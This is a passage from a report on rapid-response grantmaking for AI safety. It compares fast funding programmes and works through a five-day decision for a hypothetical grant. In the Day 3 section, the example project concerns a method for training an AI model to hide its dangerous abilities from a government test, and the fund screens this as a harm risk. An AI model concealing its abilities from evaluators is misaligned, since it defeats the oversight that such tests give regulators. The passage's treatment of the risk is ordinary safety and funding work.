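Congress provided an amount much closer to the old level. KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026) reports a bill with $9.4 billion for the main global health account, only 6% less than in 2025. In Good Judgment Inc's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), the superforecasters' middle estimate for US global health funding was 65% of the 2024 level, and they gave only about a 10% chance that Congress would provide more than 91% of that level. Unless funding had already fallen sharply in 2025, they were far too pessimistic about Congress.

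This doesn't show which forecast in the table was best, because officials can spend less than Congress provides. The Center for Global Development also distinguishes the budget from the money officials commit. Claude's forecast was closer to the budget than the experts' was, but it came from one experimental attempt with a model that is now old. GiveWell treated the result as more speculative than the others.

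Forecasts like these are also too expensive and too general for most urgent grants. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid $144,000 for the superforecasters' answers to six questions, or $24,000 per question. Even with a perfect forecast of total US spending, GiveWell would not have known whether the money for one malaria campaign would arrive by July.

A fund could test forecasts about individual projects on the applicants it refuses, because once it funds a project, it can't observe what other donors would have done. It could ask its staff and an AI system to estimate the chance that each applicant will find other money within three months, then check which ones did.

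Suppose the fund refuses 40 applicants and ten of them find the money elsewhere. A staff member who gave each a 60% chance of finding it would have a Brier score of 0.31, which is worse than saying 50% every time. An AI system that gave each a 25% chance would score about 0.19. Its forecast would give the fund a much better starting estimate for the next request, although it wouldn't identify which ten applicants would find money.

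Refused applicants are probably weaker than funded ones, so this estimate would overstate how necessary the fund's grants were. Refusing a few borderline applicants at random would help correct for this, but some of them might lose projects that the fund would otherwise have saved.

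## Judging need within five days: what the cases share, and a worked request

Reading a sound proposal for another month tells a fund little more about whether it will succeed. In five days, however, a fund can find out a good deal about whether the project needs its money, mostly by asking people who know. The fast programmes vary widely in how much of this they do:

| Programme | Time to a decision | Who decides | Proof of need | Checks afterwards |
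|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours, later 14 days | Founders, advised by 20 scientists | Applicant's word that the project needed more money | Monthly one-paragraph updates, and a survey of grantees |
| NSF's RAPID | Money usually in under a month | NSF staff | "Severe urgency" | No comparison with refereed grants |
| CERF | Work starts within 48 hours of a request, on average, in sudden crises | Emergency Relief Coordinator | A recent event and a rough estimate of need | Yearly reviews by consultants |
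| Start Fund | 72 hours | Member charities | A short alert, compared with what other members know | Report within 30 days of the project's end |
| GiveWell's grant to ALIMA | 4–6 weeks by GiveWell's count, probably at least 9 | GiveWell staff | Lost US funding and a hospital director's account | Written predictions |
| SFF's Speculation Grants | A week at best, with no promised date | One of about 40 approvers | Nothing beyond the full application | A panel values the grant |
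| BlueDot's Rapid Grants | About 5 days | BlueDot | "A clear role for funding" | Short report within 60 days |
| Future Fund's regrants | Within 72 hours | A regrantor, then staff | Little | The fund closed before its planned review |
| Bounce Back Loans | Money within 24–48 hours | Banks and other lenders | Borrower's own declaration | Turnover checks, after 93% of the money had gone |

Most of these programmes rely on the applicant's word about other sources of money, but the Start Fund has three chances to notice that a grant is unnecessary, and it still aims to choose projects within 72 hours. Under Start Network's *Start Fund Handbook* (2023), members do not release money if they conclude that local government or other local organisations can respond adequately without it. The committee that chooses projects may turn down every proposal if it thinks others have already met the need.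 A charity that later finds someone else doing the work must propose an alternative or return the money.

### What makes a decision fast

Most of the fast programmes had money set aside before requests arrived, but Fast Grants raised its money along the way.

Few people have to agree on each grant. The Start Fund belongs to more than 80 charities, but only four to seven people choose the projects for a given crisis. They typically get the proposals 90 minutes to two hours before they meet. They usually work in the affected country, so they don't need a long briefing. GiveWell likewise moved faster on malaria, which its staff knew well, than on HIV.

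Capping each payment limits the loss from any one mistake but doesn't limit the total. Britain capped each Bounce Back Loan at £50,000 and still lent £47 billion. The Start Fund has a cap for each charity and, as a guide, spends no more than £1 million on any one crisis. An AI safety fund could set a similar limit for each bill or consultation, since one might bring in ten similar requests in the same week.

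The programmes differ most in how far they rely on written criteria. CERF publishes a list of the activities it normally pays for, while the Start Fund deliberately avoids a strict checklist and trusts its members' experience. Humanitarian Outcomes found that the Start Fund's guidance covers much the same questions as CERF's, but sets no thresholds for the answers. Members can therefore respond to a kind of crisis that nobody anticipated, but two committees might treat the same crisis differently. An AI safety fund could write rules for the facts that documents can prove, such as a closing date, and use judgement to assess the quality of the plan.

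They also check at different times. Start Network vets its members beforehand and sorts them into tiers. Top-tier charities can receive up to £300,000, middle-tier charities up to £100,000, and lowest-tier charities nothing. This excludes many small local groups, so Start Network's *Tier 1 Pilot Launches to Expand Funding Access* (2026) announced a trial that gives some lowest-tier members in five countries training and access to the fund. SFF does more of its checking afterwards, through its panel.

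Checking a grant after payment can improve the next decision, but it seldom recovers money or undoes harm. A fund should therefore confirm who will receive the money, and screen for serious harm, before it pays. It can judge the quality of the results later.

### A procedure for five working days

The procedure below is original to this report, though each step comes from one of the cases. No fund has tested it as a whole. The hours are rough estimates for a request of $50,000 to $100,000.

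| Day | What the fund does | Staff time | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the deadline, and asks what later or smaller funding would achieve | 2 hours | CERF's test of a recent event; the smaller requests that PRO negotiated after the US aid cuts |
| 2 | Asks other funders, and checks the applicant's savings | 3 hours | The Start Fund's rule on other responders; the Future Fund's regret that its form had asked too little about other funding |
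| 3 | Calls references, and screens for harm and conflicts of interest | 4 hours | The Future Fund's screening of regrants; the Start Fund's ban on applicants choosing projects |
| 4 | Writes down probabilities, calculates and decides | 2 hours | GiveWell's predictions and funding guarantees |
| 5 | Finishes the legal checks and pays | 2 hours | Start Network's vetting of members; the late checks on Bounce Back Loans |

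At $60 an hour, 13 hours of work cost $780, or about 1% of an $80,000 grant. A fund making grants of a few thousand dollars should do only the first day's checks and the legal ones.

The Start Fund asks members to raise alerts by Wednesday morning where possible, so that projects can be chosen before the weekend. An AI safety fund that receives a request on a Thursday and doesn't work weekends will pay the following Wednesday, and should tell the applicant so immediately.

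### Day 1: what the deadline is, and what half the money would buy

Suppose four researchers ask for $80,000 on a Monday. A US government agency has proposed a test that companies should use to check AI models for dangerous abilities, and comments on the proposal close in 21 days. The researchers want to run experiments to measure how often the test misses such abilities. The work will take 14 days, so it must start by the following Monday.

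The fund first finds the agency's own notice. US agencies publish these in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and print the closing date on a line headed "DATES". The exact wording matters because the deadline may be for receiving comments, not sending them. In an unrelated notice (Federal Register, 2025), officials said they would consider comments received on or before 3 October, so a letter mailed that day would have been late. The fund also looks for a later notice extending the deadline and asks the agency's named contact, who says the agency does not expect to grant an extension.

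The fund then asks the group what would happen if the money came in 30 days, or in 60. Asking only whether the project is impossible without the grant encourages applicants to exaggerate. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* instead tells applicants that they can qualify even if they could go ahead without funding, and asks what the money would change, such as letting them start sooner or work full-time.

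The group answers that in 30 days the consultation will have been closed for nine days, but the group could still publish a paper. The fund thinks the paper would be worth a fifth as much as a comment submitted on time. In 60 days the lead researcher will have started another job, and the project would be worth nothing.

Finally, the fund asks what $40,000 would buy, because half the money can buy less than half the benefit. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to an Uncertain Future for Global Health* (2025) describes 4.4 million bed nets that an earlier GiveWell grant had bought for Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nobody had committed money to distribute the nets, and they could not protect anyone until someone did.

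In a smaller version costing $40,000, the group would test three AI models instead of eight and write a shorter comment. The fund estimates that this would still keep 70% of the project's value. It also asks who would legally receive the money, because a problem there could take longer to solve than everything else.

### Day 2: other funders and the group's savings

WBHM, an Alabama radio station, reports in *A matchmaking service with a twist* that PRO's staff contacted aid programmes directly to confirm that they had lost their US funding. An AI safety fund should also contact the other funders, with the applicant's permission. It can send each the same short questions: have you seen this request, did you refuse it and why, and when could you pay?

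The fund writes to five funders on Tuesday morning. Two have never heard of the project. One refused because it doesn't fund policy work, which is no evidence against the plan. The fourth, a small foundation, puts the chance that it will contribute $30,000 at 40%, but its committee meets on Thursday of the following week, three days after the work must start. The fifth doesn't reply. The fund should not count silence as a refusal, so it plans to phone on Wednesday.

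The group has no quick alternative for the full sum either. BlueDot's Rapid Grants only go up to $20,000. Its seed grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, but BlueDot takes about four weeks to decide on them, so the answer would come a week after the consultation closed.

The fund also asks for a bank statement, a list of monthly costs and the terms of existing grants. The group has $74,000 in the bank, but $45,000 is reserved for another project. Next month's salaries and rent will cost $26,000, leaving $3,000 it can safely spend. When malaria drugs ran short in 2025, GiveWell used similar evidence from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which tracked how much stock countries had left and how quickly they were using it.

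Using these answers, the approver and a second reviewer separately estimate the chance that the project would not happen in time without the fund. Their estimates are 65% and 75%, so they use 70%. The remaining 30% covers donors they haven't thought of, the silent funder, and the possibility that the group risks its payroll and starts anyway.

### Day 3: references, harm and conflicts of interest

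The fund calls one reference the group suggested and two people it did not. Each call takes about 20 minutes. The most useful question is whether the lead researcher has finished comparable work by a fixed date. One former colleague says the researcher's last report was excellent but two weeks late. The director had put the chance of finishing on time at 90%, and the fund lowers it to 75%.

A fund can handle conflicts of interest faster if it already has a rule for them. The Start Fund bars any charity that has submitted a proposal, and its partners, from helping to choose projects. In the example, the approver shared an office with the group's director until last year, so another approver decides. The fund records the connection and who replaced the original approver.

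The harm screen shows that the grant could help companies cheat on the agency's test. To show that the test fails, the group plans to describe a way of training a model to hide its abilities, and companies could use the same method. One enthusiastic approver might overlook this danger (the unilateralist's curse), so the fund chooses the second reviewer by rota. That reviewer estimates a 5% chance of $500,000 worth of harm.

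A fund can often reduce a risk without refusing the grant. The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026) states that no single issue automatically rules out a grant, and that the foundation may add conditions, change the grant's structure or delay payment while the applicant deals with a concern. Here, a delay would be the same as a refusal because the work must start on Monday. The fund instead requires the group to leave the training method out of its public comment and show it to the agency privately. The group agrees, and the reviewer lowers the estimated chance of harm to 1%. If the experiments had been worthless without publishing the method, the fund should have let the deadline pass.

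### Day 4: the calculation, and the email that reverses it

The fund writes down its estimates before it discusses the decision, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. It thinks the project will do as much good as $500,000 of its usual grants if the agency adopts a better test. It gives the work a 75% chance of being ready on time and, if so, a 40% chance of influencing the agency. The chance of success is therefore 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%, and the full project is worth $150,000 on average.

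Waiting for an ordinary round makes no sense. A late paper would be worth a fifth of $150,000, or $30,000, and would still cost $80,000. The fund can therefore compare each choice with paying nothing. Using the formula for the gain from paying now, it multiplies the project's average value by the 70% chance that the grant is needed, then subtracts the cost and the expected harm:

| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Expected harm | Result |
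|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $80,000 | $105,000 | $80,000 | $3,500 | $21,500 |
| Pay $40,000 for the smaller version | $73,500 | $40,000 | $3,500 | $30,000 |
| Pay $10,000 and guarantee another $30,000 | $73,500 | $28,000 | $3,500 | $42,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second $40,000 adds only $31,500 of benefit, so the fund prefers the smaller version. It can save more by paying $10,000 now and guaranteeing the other $30,000, which the small foundation may still pay. The group needs the $10,000 immediately because it can spare only $3,000 for computing and extra staff before the foundation decides. The fund has a 60% chance of having to pay the $30,000 itself, so its expected cost is $10,000 + 0.6 × $30,000, or $28,000.

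Before choosing the guarantee, the fund asks the foundation whether a guarantee would make it less likely to contribute, and the foundation says no. The fund should also consider what else the foundation could do with $30,000. If the foundation would spend the money just as well elsewhere, the guarantee's result falls to $30,000, the same as paying $40,000 outright.

Guarantees also take staff time, as GiveWell found with the 2025 malaria campaigns. So a fund that wants to offer one on the fourth day needs to have written a standard agreement months earlier.

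The figures are rough, so the fund tests whether plausible errors would change its decision. If the agency's chance of acting on the evidence is 20% instead of 40%, the chosen option still gains $5,250. A third expert's opinion on this point would probably not change the decision, so the fund doesn't need to spend another day getting one.

The silent funder's answer could change the decision. Suppose that funder writes on Thursday morning that it approved the full $80,000 last Friday and will send the award letter today. The group was honest, but the emergency was a false alarm. The chance that the project needs this fund falls from 70% to perhaps 5%, and paying $40,000 goes from a gain of $30,000 to a loss of $35,000. The fund should refuse, tell the group why, and ask on Friday whether the letter has arrived. If it hasn't, the fund can still act before Monday.

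In the main example, someone reaches that funder by phone on Thursday, and it says it has never considered the project. The fund approves the $10,000 and the guarantee.

### Day 5: the minimum legal checks

The fund should complete the legal checks by Friday, but it can do most of the work before anyone applies. With preparation, most of these checks take minutes:

| Check | If the fund has prepared | If it has not |
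|---|---|---|
| Does the recipient exist, and is it a charity? | Minutes to look again at the official register | A day for a domestic charity, weeks for a new foreign one |
| Will a fiscal sponsor accept the money? | One email | Weeks to find a sponsor and sign an agreement |
| Is anyone involved under sanctions? | Minutes to repeat the search | A day or more if a name seems to match |
| Does the plan include lobbying or party politics? | Minutes to compare it with a written rule | Days of legal advice |

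The first check is mostly clerical. ActionFunder, a platform that connects charities with funders, begins its *What we ask for during our due diligence checks* with the organisation's legal name, registered address and charity or company number. The fund should confirm these in the official register and check that the bank account is in the same name. If the bank details arrive by email, someone should confirm them by phoning the organisation on a number from its website, because fraudsters can send false details.

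Many small AI safety groups are not charities, so they use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the grant, takes legal responsibility for how the group spends it, and usually charges a fee. The sponsor in the example charges 5%, or $2,000 of the $40,000. The fund asks the sponsor to confirm in writing that it accepts this project and will pass on the money within one working day. Without that promise, the group could face the same kind of delay as CERF's partners, even if the fund pays on time.

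The fund asked about the recipient on Monday because a group with no sponsor probably can't meet a 21-day deadline. Some funders, such as the UK AI Safety Institute, have required a host. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has instead set up a separate route for recipients that aren't charities. It says a sister company pays some of its grants, including those to for-profit organisations.

The fund searches the official sanctions lists for the group, its sponsor, their directors and anyone who will receive a large share of the money. It should repeat the search on the day it pays, because governments update the lists. A common name may produce a false match, which staff can usually resolve with a date of birth.

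The limits on political work depend on the country and the type of funder. US tax law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates for office, but allows them some lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation. A comment to an agency about its own rules normally isn't lobbying, but if the group also planned to urge members of Congress to vote for a bill, that part of its work would be. A private foundation faces a tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, while a public charity can pay for some lobbying within its own limit. British charities may campaign on policies that further their purposes, but may not support a political party. BlueDot publishes a short rule that bars party-political donations, campaigning for parties and anything unlawful in Britain or the applicant's own country.

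A lawyer can prepare a similar rule in advance, together with a standard award letter. Some permissions must be obtained beforehand. For example, a US private foundation generally needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure before it pays individuals for study or travel.

The fund sends the award letter on Thursday evening, the sponsor signs it on Friday morning, and the fund transfers $10,000 that day. Banks may not complete the transfer until Monday. The Start Fund lets charities spend against a grant from the start date in the award letter, even if the money has not yet arrived. The example group can do the same because its sponsor has agreed to cover three days of costs.

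### Scoring the decision, including the refusals

Suppose the foundation turns the group down the following Thursday. The fund pays the remaining $30,000, and the group submits its comment a day early. The fund can now score two forecasts. Its 75% forecast that the work would be on time gets a Brier score of 0.06, and the foundation's 40% estimate that it would approve the grant gets 0.16. It will take longer to find out whether the agency listened, so the fund sets a date a year later to read the final rule.

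The fund can't score its most important forecast, the 70% chance that the project would not have happened without it. GiveWell had the same difficulty with its emergency supplies of malaria drugs. It thinks they helped prevent a national shortage in Malawi, but says it is always difficult to work out what would have happened without them.

Refused applicants provide much of the missing evidence. The fund can write to each of them after three months and again after a year to ask whether the work went ahead, when it started, who paid for it and what was lost because of the delay. For a consultation, it can often check the agency's public file of comments instead. If the fund refuses 40 requests a year and each follow-up takes 15 minutes, one round takes ten hours.

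Some applicants won't reply, and groups that have closed are probably the least likely to. Suppose 24 of the 40 answer, and nine of those 24 (38%) found other money in time. The true share among all 40 could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the others found money, to 63%, if all of them did. Checking websites and staff pages would narrow this range. PRO kept a similar record of why aid projects left its list.

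The fund should also record the reason for each refusal, so that it can check refusals based on another funder's promise to pay separately from those based on possible harm. If promised money often failed to arrive, the fund would need to ask for stronger proof than an email. If most applicants refused for "no real deadline" later lost staff or missed their chance, the fund has been too sceptical about deadlines.

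Publishing the results makes the awkward ones harder to ignore. In *Taking Lessons from a Year of Aid Cuts into 2026* (2025), GiveWell's chief executive and research director discuss what GiveWell got wrong in its response to the cuts. They could do so partly because GiveWell had written down its reasoning at the time. A fund that makes 20 grants a year could publish a single page with its average forecast scores and the share of refused projects that went ahead anyway.

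### Would larger reserves make rapid grants unnecessary?

The group in the example spends $26,000 a month. With three months' costs in free savings, it would have had $78,000, almost the whole sum it asked for. It could have started work on Monday morning and applied to an ordinary round to refill its savings. On this view, funders should give groups adequate reserves and would then need few rapid-response funds.

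Much of the evidence supports this. METR's investigators could start at once because they already had salaries. American labs with several grants coped better with a late payment than those with only one, and Rosenbaum saw a similar pattern among aid organisations after the 2025 cuts. A group with reserves also avoids the five days of questions and doesn't have to persuade anyone that its deadline is real.

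But reserves tie up more money than a shared fund does. Suppose 50 groups each hold $78,000, for a total of $3.9 million, and each has a one-in-five chance of an urgent $80,000 need in a given year. On average, ten groups a year will need a total of $800,000. If their emergencies are independent, a shared fund of $1.28 million, a third of the combined reserves, could meet every request in about 98% of years.

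The shared fund loses this advantage when one event affects most of the groups at once. If a large donor fails and 40 of the 50 groups need money in the same month, they would ask for $3.2 million. Their own reserves would have covered nearly all of that, but the shared fund would run out after 16 grants. After FTX collapsed, Jaan Tallinn doubled the budgets of SFF's approvers, according to *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets*. One reader understood this as mostly bringing forward money from the next round, which would leave less for later applicants.

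Reserves also don't help people who don't yet have an organisation, such as two researchers deciding whether to leave an AI company. A new group can't show a funder several years of accounts, and few donors will fund its reserves before it has done any work. A group spending its own reserves also doesn't automatically get a second opinion. In the example, the fund's reviewer noticed the dangerous training method, which the group might otherwise have published.

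A rapid-response fund can also unintentionally discourage saving. If it refuses groups with money in the bank, careful groups lose grants to those that have spent everything. The fund could avoid this by disregarding savings equal to three months of an applicant's costs. A group with $78,000 and monthly costs of $26,000 would then count as having nothing to spare, while one with the same costs and $200,000 would have $122,000 to spare and could pay for an $80,000 project itself.

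A fund can check its own records to see how many of its applicants' requests reserves would have prevented. If 15 of its last 20 grants went to established groups for sums below three months' costs, reserves would have prevented most of the requests. In that case, the fund should ask those groups' main funders to include money for reserves in their next ordinary grants, and keep its own money for newcomers and for emergencies too large for any one group's reserves to cover.
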